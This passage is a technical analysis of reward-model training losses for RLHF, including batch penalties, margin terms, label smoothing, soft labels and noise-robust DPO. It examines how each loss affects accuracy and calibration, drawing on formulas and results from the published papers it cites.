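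The normalized and boosted losses may instead have failed because they constrain where zero falls for each prompt, rather than because of how they changed the size of the margin. The plain loss leaves the zero point free for each prompt. The normalized loss is lowest when the two scores in a pair are exact opposites, and the boosted loss favours a positive score for every chosen response and a negative score for every rejected one. Both therefore push the score of a good answer that narrowly loses below zero, and the score of a poor answer that narrowly wins on another prompt above zero.

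The scale of the rewards alone cannot explain any of these results, because it doesn't affect Kendall's tau. The losses must have changed what the models learned about responses. The experiments did not measure calibration, so they can't show whether the models that ranked responses better also produced more accurate probabilities.

Even the batch penalty left most of the problem unsolved. In the larger Qwen model, it raised tau from 0.705 to 0.720 on new prompts, and from 0.587 to 0.611 on new prompts with new response models. The drop between the two tests shrank only from 0.118 to 0.110. If the spread of hidden-state lengths were the main reason for that drop, a penalty that reduced the spread should have shrunk the drop more.

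### What the batch penalty restrains

Hong and colleagues add the penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss with a weight λ. Their formula for it is

(sum of all scores in the batch / 2B)²

where B is the number of pairs, so that there are 2B scores. This is the square of the batch's mean score. Its gradient with respect to any one score is the mean divided by B, which is the same for every response. If the mean is zero, the gradient vanishes, however extreme the individual scores are. A batch with scores of 10, −10, 1 and −1 has no penalty.

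The paper states a different gradient, r / B, which is proportional to each response's own score. This would restrain outliers, as Hong and colleagues say the penalty does, but it is the gradient of another formula, the mean of the squared scores (their sum divided by 2B). For the same four scores, that mean is 50.5.

Only one of the two formulas depends on the margin. If s is the average of the two scores in a pair and m is the margin, the chosen response scores s + m/2 and the rejected one scores s − m/2. The mean score of a batch is then the mean of the s values, because the margins cancel out. The mean of the squared scores is the mean of s² + m²/4, which increases with the margin.

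Penalizing the mean of the squares gives the loss a finite minimum even for a pair whose label is perfectly predictable. For a pair with s = 0, the loss is lowest when 1 − σ(m) = λm/2, which puts the margin at about 7.8 for λ = 0.0001, 5.8 for 0.001 and 3.9 for 0.01. At λ = 0.01, the penalty would limit the predicted probability to about 0.98. Penalizing the square of the mean sets no such limit at any λ and can affect margins only indirectly, because the same network produces all the scores.

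The paper supports both readings. The method's name, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, fits the formula, while the paper's explanation of how the method works fits the gradient. Hong and colleagues have released their code, so anyone adopting the penalty can check which version it computes.

Reward centering, an older technique, resembles the printed formula. It adds the square of r_c + r_r to the loss for each pair. Hugging Face credits the technique to *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023), a study of reward model ensembles. TRL leaves it off by default, and the example in the documentation uses a weight of 0.01. EasyDeL, another training library, averages the same squared sum over the pairs in a batch.

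| Penalty | In terms of s and m | What it restrains directly |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the batch mean | (mean of s)² | the average score of the batch |
| Reward centering | mean of 4s² | the average score of each pair |
| Mean of the squares | mean of (s² + m²/4) | the average score and the margin of each pair |

Reward centering is stricter than penalizing the square of the batch mean, because a pair with a high average cannot cancel out a pair with a low one. But it fixes only the offset and doesn't limit the margin, so a pair with scores of 50 and −50 has a margin of 100 and no penalty. Centering is useful when scores from several reward models have to be combined, since each model's zero point is otherwise arbitrary. The TRL guide on Mintlify also recommends it to help prevent reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model. For a single reward model, that benefit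 is doubtful in theory, because shifting all the scores for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best.

### Hard pairs, easy pairs and reinforcement learning

Hong and colleagues next trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with their penalty on Skywork's preference pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, which groups its comparisons by style. In the hard comparisons the wrong answer has the more appealing style, for instance because it is longer or better formatted, and in the easy ones the right answer does. The baseline was the model Skywork released.

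| Penalty weight λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, without improving overall accuracy, as one would expect if the model had come to rely less on style. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade, because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs correlated most strongly with the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on easy pairs barely correlated with it. The baseline came from a different training run, but its scores were almost the same as those of the model with the weakest penalty, so differences between the runs probably explain little of the shift.

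The steady change with λ also suggests that the penalty uses the mean of the squares rather than the square of the batch mean. Once the scores are centred, the square of the batch mean is close to zero, so a hundredfold increase in its weight should matter less than the table suggests. The mean of the squares still acts on every pair. This does not prove which formula was used, since batch means fluctuate around zero and a large λ would penalize those fluctuations too.

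The plain model's hidden states suggest overfitting. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors uses. For Skywork's model it was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, so the model used fewer directions for the training responses than for new ones. With the penalty, the figures were 33.5 and 33.6.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the difference carried over to reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each of two Qwen reward models from the UltraFeedback experiment, one trained with the plain loss and one with the penalty. They used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. They trained for five passes over the prompts and used ArmoRM for the gold score.

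Both policies kept earning higher rewards from their own reward models. The gold score from ArmoRM stalled in the second half of training under the plain loss but kept rising under the penalty. Hong and colleagues suggest that the plain reward model's scores are least reliable at the high end, where hidden states tend to be longest.

A difference in reward scale probably doesn't explain much of this pattern, since the plotted rewards cover a range of about two points in both runs. Larger scores could produce the same pattern because both runs used the same penalty strength β, and larger scores would in effect weaken the penalty. The more serious limitation is that the comparison covers one small policy and one pair of reward models.

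A second reinforcement learning experiment used the eight-billion-parameter reward models, with λ at 0.001. The policies were tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with reference answers. The starting policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 2.6%. Training against Skywork's model raised this to 8.4%, and training against the penalized model raised it to 9.0%. The 7% gain that Hong and colleagues report is the relative difference between 8.4% and 9.0%. The absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error of about one point for a benchmark of 805 prompts.

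The effect on length was much larger. The starting policy's answers averaged 2,247 in length, and training against Skywork's model barely changed that (2,180). Training against the penalized model cut it to 1,337 with no loss in win rate. This agrees with the RM-Bench result, where style had less influence on the penalized model.

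## Margin terms in the loss

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction of a preference. Many annotators also record its strength, for instance on a scale from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", and a margin term puts that rating into the loss. It is a number m subtracted from the score difference:

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

Here m is the added number, not the margin itself. With m = 3, a pair whose scores differ by 3 has a loss of 0.693, the same as a tied pair under the plain loss, so the model has to separate a pair further to reach the same loss. A hinge loss stops falling once a pair reaches its threshold, but this loss keeps falling beyond m.

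*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of open language models, introduced the margin term for reward models. Meta wanted a large gap between two responses' scores when annotators found one much better than the other. It tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades of preference, as Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Binary Preferences*.

### What the term does to stated probabilities

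Suppose a share p of labellers prefers response A to response B, and every label on the pair carries the same m. Let d be A's score minus B's. The loss is −log σ(d − m) when the labeller picks A and −log σ(−d − m) when the labeller picks B, so the expected loss is

p log(1 + e^(m − d)) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^(m + d))

Its slope is zero where p σ(m − d) = (1 − p) σ(m + d). Writing k = e^−m turns this condition into a quadratic equation in e^d, and its positive root gives the best score difference:

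d = ln( [(2p − 1) + √((2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)k²)] / (2(1 − p)k) )

Without a margin term, k is 1 and the formula reduces to the calibrated target, ln(p / (1 − p)). At 75% agreement, a margin of m = 1 raises the best difference from 1.10 to 1.78, so the model's predicted probability is 86% when it should be 75%.

| Share preferring A | Stated with m = 1 | Stated with m = 2 | Stated with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
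| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 83% |
| 75% | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

This overconfidence has nothing to do with memorization or small datasets. A model with unlimited data and a perfect fit would still have it.

Adding a margin m to the loss makes the probabilities of the two possible labels sum to less than 1. With tied scores and m = 1, each label gets a probability of 0.27, and the remaining 0.46 goes to an outcome that never occurs in the data. This remainder shrinks as the scores move apart, so the model can lower its loss by exaggerating any preference in the data.

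If m is the same for every pair, the developer can recover the true odds exactly from p / (1 − p) = (1 + k e^d) / (1 + k e^−d). This doesn't work with rating-based margins, because a new pair has no rating and its m is unknown. Dividing all score differences by a single temperature is only a rough correction, because the right temperature varies with agreement. At m = 1 it is 1.62 for pairs with 75% agreement and 1.41 for pairs with 90%. The developer has to fit the conversion from score difference to probability on held-out pairs, and a curve with more than one parameter will probably fit better.

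The margin term can be useful when labellers on one side have stronger preferences than those on the other. Suppose labels for A carry a margin of m_A and labels for B a margin of m_B. The best reward difference is then the formula's value at the average of the two margins, plus half of m_A − m_B. If labellers split evenly, but A's supporters call it significantly better (3) and B's supporters call theirs slightly better (1), the best difference is 1, whereas the plain loss would give 0. A developer who wants the reward to reflect how much people care, as well as how many prefer each response, may prefer the loss with margins. But the reward difference then no longer gives the probability that the next labeller picks A.

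### Weighting the loss instead

*HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced a second way to use the same ratings, the scaled loss. It multiplies the loss by a weight w, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

loss = −w log σ(r_c − r_r)

Weighting a pair by 3 is equivalent to showing it to the model three times. If every label on a pair has the same weight w, then w multiplies the whole expected loss for that pair, and the minimum stays at σ(d) = p. Weighting therefore affects which pairs the model fits best when it cannot fit them all, but unlike a margin term, it does not change the target for any pair.

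The one exception is when the weight depends on which response wins. The best odds are then p·w_A / ((1 − p)·w_B). If 75% of labellers strongly prefer A (weight 3) and the rest slightly prefer B (weight 1), the model's odds for A are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. In this case the scaled loss, like the margin term, mixes strength of preference into the probability.

The two losses also differ on pairs that the model has memorized. At large score differences, a margin term of 3 makes the loss about 20 times steeper, while a weight of 3 makes it only 3 times steeper. Since score differences on separable data grow with the logarithm of training time, the margin term eventually adds about 3 to the score difference, and the weight adds about 1.1.

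### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta trained Llama 2's reward models for one pass over the data and found that the margin term made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with clearly different responses. The term also split the scores into two groups, more sharply with larger margins.

Llama 2's accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how the margin term could affect calibration. The table gives the final helpfulness model's accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test set. The last column shows the results of the formula above for margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, assuming the model can recognize the grade of a pair but not which pairs it gets wrong.

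| Annotator's rating | Accuracy | Stated probability implied by the margin term |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 98% |
| Better | 67.5% | 89% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 69% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55% |

The predicted probability would be roughly 20 points too high in each of the top two grades. Meta thought accuracy on clearly different responses mattered most for the policy. Before reinforcement learning, Meta whitened the scores, shifting and rescaling them to a standard spread. Whitening removes overall inflation of the scale but leaves the scores split into two groups.

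Meta then dropped the term. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the decision to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. For some prompts, annotators had also begun editing the chosen response to improve it, which produced a ranking of three responses. These rankings may supply some of the information that the ratings had supplied.

*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) lists UltraRM, an openly released reward model, as another model trained with the margin term. Lambert concludes that training on preference strength has not become standard practice.

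### Three comparisons on reward models

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade preferences in HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, on a four-step scale like Meta's. Training with these margins raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH test set and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded. These gains are small, and the baseline was weak, since a plain seven-billion-parameter Llama model in the same paper reached 71.7% on HH.

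Part of the motivation is also doubtful, because small margins can be appropriate. If a model is right 61% of the time and its margins don't separate its correct predictions from its wrong ones, its score differences should be only 0.44 to be calibrated. Qin and colleagues found that plain reward models gave most pairs a margin near zero, and they interpreted this as a lack of confidence that training should correct.

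HelpSteer2-Preference compared the losses more carefully. NVIDIA's researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 pairs with the plain, margin and scaled losses, and chose a learning rate for each. They repeated the comparison from two starting points, the ordinary language model and a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons.

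| Starting model | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness predictor | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

From the first starting point, the margin term left overall accuracy unchanged at 91.5%, but accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.6% on safety and fell from 97.9% to 94.8% on reasoning. From the second, the margin term raised overall accuracy by 0.3 points, which is within the benchmark's sampling error of at least half a point. The helpfulness predictor had scored 93.0%, so only the scaled loss improved on it.

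The 2026 study by Afsharrad and colleagues is broader. They trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which gives six settings. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six on RewardBench, with averages of 76.8% and 75.4%. On RM-Bench the margin loss won four of the six, with averages of 62.8% and 62.0%. Which loss does better often changes between models, and each result comes from a single random seed, so neither is reliably better. The main comparison leaves out the plain loss, so it can't show whether either loss is better than ignoring the ratings.

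They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The model learns a threshold t for each grade along with the scores, and the probability that A is better by at least that grade is σ(d − t). The probability of exactly "slightly better" is then the probability of "at least slightly better" minus that of "at least better". The margin loss −log σ(d − m), with m set to a grade's threshold, is the loss for "at least this much better", so it penalizes score differences that are too small for the grade but not ones that are too large. Ordinal regression penalizes both, so a pair rated "slightly better" has a finite best score difference even if its label is perfectly predictable. The exception is the top grade, where a larger difference always lowers the loss.

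The thresholds need a penalty because scores and thresholds can grow together without limit on data the model can fit perfectly. Without the penalty, the thresholds kept growing throughout training. The version with the same thresholds for both directions had the best averages, 78.5% on RewardBench and 63.8% on RM-Bench, though it came first in only half of the RewardBench settings.

### Margins without strength ratings

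Strength ratings cost money and annotators use the scales differently, so several methods get the margin from another source. Qin and colleagues also tried using the mean margin of the training batch as m for pairs whose margin was below that mean. Averaged over six datasets, this raised accuracy by 2.1 points for a 410-million-parameter model and by 0.4 points for a seven-billion-parameter model. The required margin rises with the model's own margins, so the method adds to the margin growth that the plain loss already produces. *Secrets of RLHF Part II* takes its margins from an ensemble of reward models and combines them with soft labels.

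Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the model's current margin between C and D becomes the margin term for A and B. The training program treats this margin term as fixed, since the model could otherwise lower its loss by reversing the weaker preference. The first version was unstable because the margins had no upper limit, so they clip the margin term to between 0 and 10 and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model. *ResponseRank* (2025) has a similar aim but ranks groups of comparisons by strength. For a group with only one comparison, its loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

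Chittepu and colleagues tested their method in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the policy makes it than the starting model did. The table gives results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over six seeds. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, and they used differences between its AI-generated ratings as margins or weights. The win rates are against the policy trained without a margin, with UltraRM as the judge.

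| Loss | Accuracy, about 60,000 pairs | Win rate | Accuracy, 5,000 pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2% | – | 62.8% | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% | 61.5% | 53.1% |
| Rating difference as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Rating difference as weight | 72.1% | 53.7% | 64.0% | 50.7% |
| Preferences over preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
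| Preferences over preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% | – | – |

The last two rows differ in how the researchers matched up the preferences. Iterative sampling compares every pair with two weaker ones, so each pair gets the same amount of training. Random sampling draws two pairs and trains on the stronger, so a pair stronger than 90% of the others gets nine times as much training as one stronger than 10%. Random sampling therefore gives stronger preferences more weight as well as applying a margin. Iterative sampling did much better than random sampling on weak preferences and worse on strong ones, which raised accuracy but produced a less successful policy.

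Weights slightly improved accuracy, and margins improved the policy's answers. Even with a margin of 1 for every pair, which contains no information about preference strength, the policy won 55% of comparisons, although accuracy did not improve. Some of the benefit may therefore come from moving the policy further from its starting point. The judge, UltraRM, is also not neutral, because it was trained on UltraFeedback with a margin term. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge, the length-adjusted win rates were 11.7% without a margin, 12.4% with rating-based margins and 14.2% with random sampling, each uncertain by about one point.

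Chittepu and colleagues support the preference for strong pairs with a generalization bound, an upper limit on the error rate on new data. For rewards that are linear in fixed features, their bound depends on

√(1/m₁² + 1/m₂² + … + 1/m_N²)

where m₁ to m_N are the margins of the N training pairs. Small margins dominate this sum: one pair with a margin of 0.1 contributes as much as 100 pairs with a margin of 1. Random sampling leaves out most of the weak pairs, and so makes the sum smaller. This is not a reason to enlarge every margin, though. Doubling them all halves the expression, but the bound holds for weights of limited length, and such a model may be unable to meet the larger margins. The bound also concerns only the ranking of responses, so a model could satisfy it and be badly overconfident.

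*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model for role-playing chatbots, computes the margin from the probabilities the model itself assigns to the two responses. Its Act-Adaptive Margin M is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If the model assigns the rejected response a higher probability, M is negative and the loss requires less separation between the two rewards.

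This margin affects calibration differently from the others because M changes sign when the label is reversed. The loss is then an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on d − M, and the best score difference is ln(p / (1 − p)) + M. M can be computed for a new pair without a rating, so subtracting it from d restores a proper probability. The uncorrected score mixes people's preferences with how likely the text is. The published formula sums over all tokens, which would lower the scores of long responses.

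Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the Bradley-Terry model in ranking preferences. They had about 4,600 expert-labelled pairs for one aspect of role-play and 4,900 for another, but their improved model also learned from 20,000 unlabelled examples. The 13% therefore measures the effect of the whole method, not of the margin alone.

### Do the gains survive more data?

The gains in accuracy are likely to fade as the training data grows. When one kind of response is clearly better, labellers choose it consistently, and a model that sees enough such pairs will learn a large score difference from the plain loss. Strength ratings provide the same information with fewer pairs. The distortion of the target does not shrink with more data.

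The evidence only partly supports this account. Llama 3 fits it. The smaller gains that Qin and colleagues found in larger models also fit, if larger models need fewer examples to learn the same thing. But in the DPO experiments, rating-based margins lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with 5,000 pairs and raised it by 0.7 points with 60,000. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compared a plain model with one trained "with margin", although its formula is a weight on the loss. On 31,000 role-play examples, the weighted model's overall score was 0.7 points higher. When the researchers added an equal number of general preference pairs, the lead grew to 1.6 points.

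Only the DPO experiments varied the amount of data while keeping its source and the model fixed. They did not involve a separate reward model, and they show no steady trend, since with 7,500 pairs the margins raised accuracy by about one point. A margin term is most likely to remain useful where ratings contain information that choices don't, such as when a minority cares much more than the majority. For ordinary preference data, a weight is the safer choice because it did at least as well in most of the RewardBench comparisons and usually distorts the target less.

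### Accuracy without calibration

The overconfidence in the tables above is a mathematical prediction. No study here reports whether the probabilities from a reward model trained with a margin term match labellers' choices.

Some of the papers use "calibrated" for other properties. In Llama 2, it means that average scores rose with the quality ratings that three annotators gave to single responses. HelpSteer2-Preference calls Bradley-Terry models uncalibrated because their scores have no fixed range; those of its best model ran from −33.5 to 2.7. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* measures a calibration error, but only for its own method and an untrained baseline, and it groups scores into bad, normal and good instead of comparing pairs of responses.

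Afsharrad and colleagues compared a plain Bradley-Terry model with an ordinal regression model on RewardBench. The plain model made 433 errors, in which it scored the wrong response higher by 3.8 on average, equivalent to 98% confidence in the wrong answer. The ordinal model made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.5, and Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that it is much better calibrated. The drop in errors is an improvement, but the smaller gap could reflect a smaller scale, since the penalty on the thresholds also holds down the scores. Dividing every score of the plain model by eight would shrink its average gap to about 0.5 without correcting any errors.

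## Label smoothing and soft labels

A margin term or a weight changes how strongly the loss pushes two scores apart, but a pair that always gets the same label still has no finite best margin. Label smoothing creates one by replacing the label 1 with 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant. With m again standing for the margin, the loss for a pair becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

### A finite target and its cost

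Since log σ(−m) equals log σ(m) − m, the smoothed loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus εm, a fixed charge on every unit of margin. Its slope is ε − (1 − σ(m)), which is zero where σ(m) = 1 − ε. The best margin is therefore

m = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

This is 2.20 at ε = 0.1 and 4.60 at ε = 0.01. Beyond that point, a wider margin raises the loss.

The cap is most useful when a model has memorized its labels. In the earlier example, a model has learned 99% of its training labels despite a 75–25 split among labellers. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers its favoured margin from 4.60 to 2.11, and the best possible loss on new pairs falls from 1.16 to 0.64, close to the minimum of 0.56. The ranking of responses is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the smaller margin.

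Smoothing biases the predictions of a model that has not memorized the labels. If a share p of labellers prefers A, the smoothed labels for A average ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and the model learns to predict that average instead of p.

| Share preferring A | Stated with ε = 0.1 | Calibrated score difference | Difference with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.85 |
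| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 100% | 90% | no limit | 2.20 |

Disagreement among labellers already reduces the margin on a pair, and smoothing reduces it further, which makes the model underconfident. A developer therefore can't set ε from the agreement rate alone. With 75% agreement and ε = 0.25, a model that has memorized every label gives the correct probability of 75%, but a model that has memorized none gives only 62.5%.

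In principle, a developer can undo the shrinkage by converting a stated probability s into (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε), which turns 70% back into 75% when ε = 0.1. For a reward model this is only approximate, because each response has a single score that is used in every comparison. Suppose 90% of labellers prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that 98.8% prefer A to C. With smoothing, the target margins for these three comparisons become 1.52, 1.52 and 2.09. No set of scores can match all three, because the first two margins add up to 3.03 and the third would have to equal their sum.

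### Correcting known errors pushes the other way

Developers often use smoothing as a defence against wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, contrast it with a loss that removes the effect of wrong labels. They assume that each label has a known probability ε of being flipped. They call the smoothed loss conservative DPO, a name they credit to Mitchell, and propose this one instead:

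loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random label flips, the corrected loss equals the plain loss on the correct labels. It simplifies to −log σ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε), where m is the reward margin and ε is the flip probability. The second term rewards larger margins, which label smoothing penalizes.

The smoothed and corrected losses can move the same pair's margin in opposite directions. At a margin of 3, the plain loss has a slope of −0.047, so training widens the margin slowly. With ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss has a slope of +0.053, so training narrows the margin. With the same ε, the corrected loss has a slope of −0.172, so training widens the margin more than three times as fast as under the plain loss.

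If 75% of the labels on a pair favour A, training with the plain loss leads the model to assign A a probability of 75%. Smoothing lowers this to 70%, and the correction raises it to 81%. The corrected figure is right if a tenth of the labels are slips, such as misclicks, because a true preference of 81% for A would then produce 75% of labels favouring A. If the labels contain no slips and people disagree, the corrected model is overconfident.

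The correction is risky for a model that can memorize, because the corrected loss has no lower bound on a pair that always gets the same label. At ε = 0.1, it keeps falling by at least 0.125 for every unit of margin, so the margin can grow in proportion to training time rather than to its logarithm. Chowdhury and colleagues prove their guarantees for weights of limited size, which excludes this case. The loss −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], which fits the probability of the noisy label directly, avoids the problem because it can't fall below −log(1 − ε). They reject this loss because its average differs from the clean loss, but with enough data, the same score difference minimizes both this loss and theirs.

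They tested the losses on film reviews written by GPT-2, with a sentiment classifier as the gold reward model. They built 10,000 training pairs and then flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table gives the average gold reward of the resulting policies.

| Labels and loss | Reward model and PPO | DPO, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, plain loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Noisy labels, plain loss | 0.78 | 0.88 |
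| Noisy labels, smoothing | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Noisy labels, correction | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Smoothing helped the reward model and hurt DPO, and the correction worked best for both. Some of the PPO result may come from the scale of the rewards, since larger scores weaken the penalty for leaving the starting policy. With 40% flips and ε = 0.4, the score difference that minimizes the loss for a pair with an obvious winner is 0.41 under the plain loss and 0.08 under smoothing, while the correction puts no limit on the difference. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because smoothing gives the smallest scores and still beat the plain loss. Chowdhury and colleagues measured rewards and win rates, not calibration.

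Labellers probably make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones, so using one flip rate for the whole dataset corrects the close pairs too little and the obvious ones too much.

### A separate label for each pair

Soft labels give each pair its own target instead of applying one smoothing constant to every pair. For a pair with label y, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(y / (1 − y)), so the margin is calibrated if y equals the true share of labellers who prefer the first response. This holds even for a model that memorizes the label, because with a label of 0.75 the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.10 and rises beyond it.

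The vote share is a poor soft label when few people have voted. If all three voters prefer the same response, the label is 1 and the margin again has no limit. A standard statistical remedy is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which lowers the label to 0.8, corresponding to a margin of 1.39. But most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so developers usually have to get soft labels from a model.

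### Using an ensemble to find doubtful labels

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH conversations, each with the data in a different random order. They measured the strength of each preference by the ten models' average margin. A refusal to reveal a singer's home address, paired with a response that offered one, had a strength of 9.16. Two nearly identical questions about a running routine had a strength of 0.003. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, meaning the models on average still preferred the rejected response after training on the label.

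To check the measure, they sorted held-out pairs by strength into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the strongest group, 54.4% of a group with strength near zero and 16.4% of the weakest group. They then trained a new model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The model trained on the strongest tenth did well but was not the best.

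Wang and colleagues call the weakest pairs incorrect. The results show that these labels contradict the general pattern, but a minority of labellers with consistent tastes of their own would produce the same results as careless labellers.

They next tried three remedies on different parts of the data: flipping the labels, using soft labels, and adding an adaptive margin (a margin term equal to the pair's strength). Their "soft labels" are uniform smoothing applied to a selected group.

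| Training pairs | Plain loss | Flipped labels | Soft labels | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest tenth | worse than chance | clear improvement | less harm from wrong labels | further gain after flipping, largest with soft labels |
| 30th to 40th percentile | about chance | not tried | almost no effect | slight gain |
| Strongest tenth | training loss quickly near 0, validation loss rising | not tried | training loss stayed well above 0, large gain | small gain alone, large with soft labels |

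This pattern mostly fits the formula for the smoothed target. When labels are close to random, the best margin is near zero with or without smoothing. When they are almost perfectly predictable, only smoothing limits the margin. On the weakest pairs, smoothing with ε below 0.5 can reduce the effect of a wrong label but can't reverse it, so the model still learns to prefer the wrong response.

The gain on held-out pairs is the relevant evidence of better learning. The higher training loss on the strongest pairs doesn't show this by itself, because a smoothed loss can't fall below 0.325 at ε = 0.1, however well the model fits. For the same reason, the training losses of smoothed and plain runs aren't comparable.

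Unlike Meta's margin term, the adaptive margin can be negative. The paper's formula puts the strength outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, but the intended formula is presumably −log σ(r_c − r_r − strength). One pair in the paper, about studying for a test, has a strength of −5.86, so its loss is only 0.003 when its two scores are equal. Doubtful labels therefore have little effect on training. On trustworthy pairs, the margin counts the same evidence twice. If the ensemble is calibrated, the score difference that minimizes the loss is twice the calibrated one, so at 75% agreement the new model would give a probability of 90%.

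On the full dataset, Wang and colleagues compared the plain loss with four alternatives: flipping labels, adding a margin, doing both, and combining the margin with soft labels for pairs of negative strength. The plain loss and the margin alone were the most accurate on the original held-out labels, peaking after about 4,500 steps. Their accuracy fluctuated on labels from GPT-4, whereas the three methods that changed doubtful labels were stable and did better overall.

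The paper attributes the higher accuracy on the original labels to overfitting noise. But no model can predict random mistakes on held-out pairs, so the more accurate models must have learned something systematic about the labellers. This may be a bias worth removing, although the plain model was better at predicting the next labeller's choice.

Flipping the weakest tenth of the labels also made the predictions extreme sooner. Most predicted probabilities on both training and held-out pairs were close to 0 or 1 by about 5,000 steps, compared with about 10,000 under the plain loss. Flipping removes contradictions between labels that hold margins down, so a cleaner dataset can produce larger margins. Given how often Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers, probabilities near 0 and 1 are almost certainly overconfident here. The paper reports accuracy and loss but no measure of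 calibration.

### Letting the model revise its labels

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, soften labels with the reward model that is being trained, to address a problem with rare comparisons. Suppose three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and labellers compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the difference between the first two scores. The single comparison gives an infinite estimate of the difference between the first and third, because the loss on a single unsoftened label has no minimum. With probability 0.27, the third response wins that comparison and its score grows without limit. A policy trained on these scores would then choose the third response, even though its true score is 0.

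Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Update the model on the current labels, which at first are 0 or 1.
2. Replace each label y by (1 − β)y + βs, where s is the model's new stated probability for that pair.

For language models they set β to 0.7, which changes labels quickly. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6 after the first round. A label of 1 for A becomes 0.72 and a label of 0 becomes 0.42. If the prediction stays at 0.6, the next round changes them to 0.64 and 0.55, so the label that originally favoured B now slightly favours A. An overconfident model barely softens the labels it agrees with. At a prediction of 0.95, a label of 1 becomes 0.965, which still allows a margin of 3.3.

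Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation of why brief training with ordinary labels works. If all scores start equal, then after one gradient step over the whole dataset

r(a) − r(b) = (α / 2n) · [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of b − losses of b)]

where α is the step size and n the number of comparisons. Their theorem omits the factor 1/(2n), which affects the scale but not the ranking. In the example, the first response has about 460 more wins than losses, the second has about 460 more losses than wins, and the third is one ahead or one behind. Its single comparison can no longer make it the favourite.

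The drawback is that one gradient step favors responses that are popular in the dataset. A response that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons scores higher than one that wins all of its ten. A response that has never been compared also scores higher than one that usually loses. A real first pass takes hundreds or thousands of steps, so the theorem is at most a rough guide to it.

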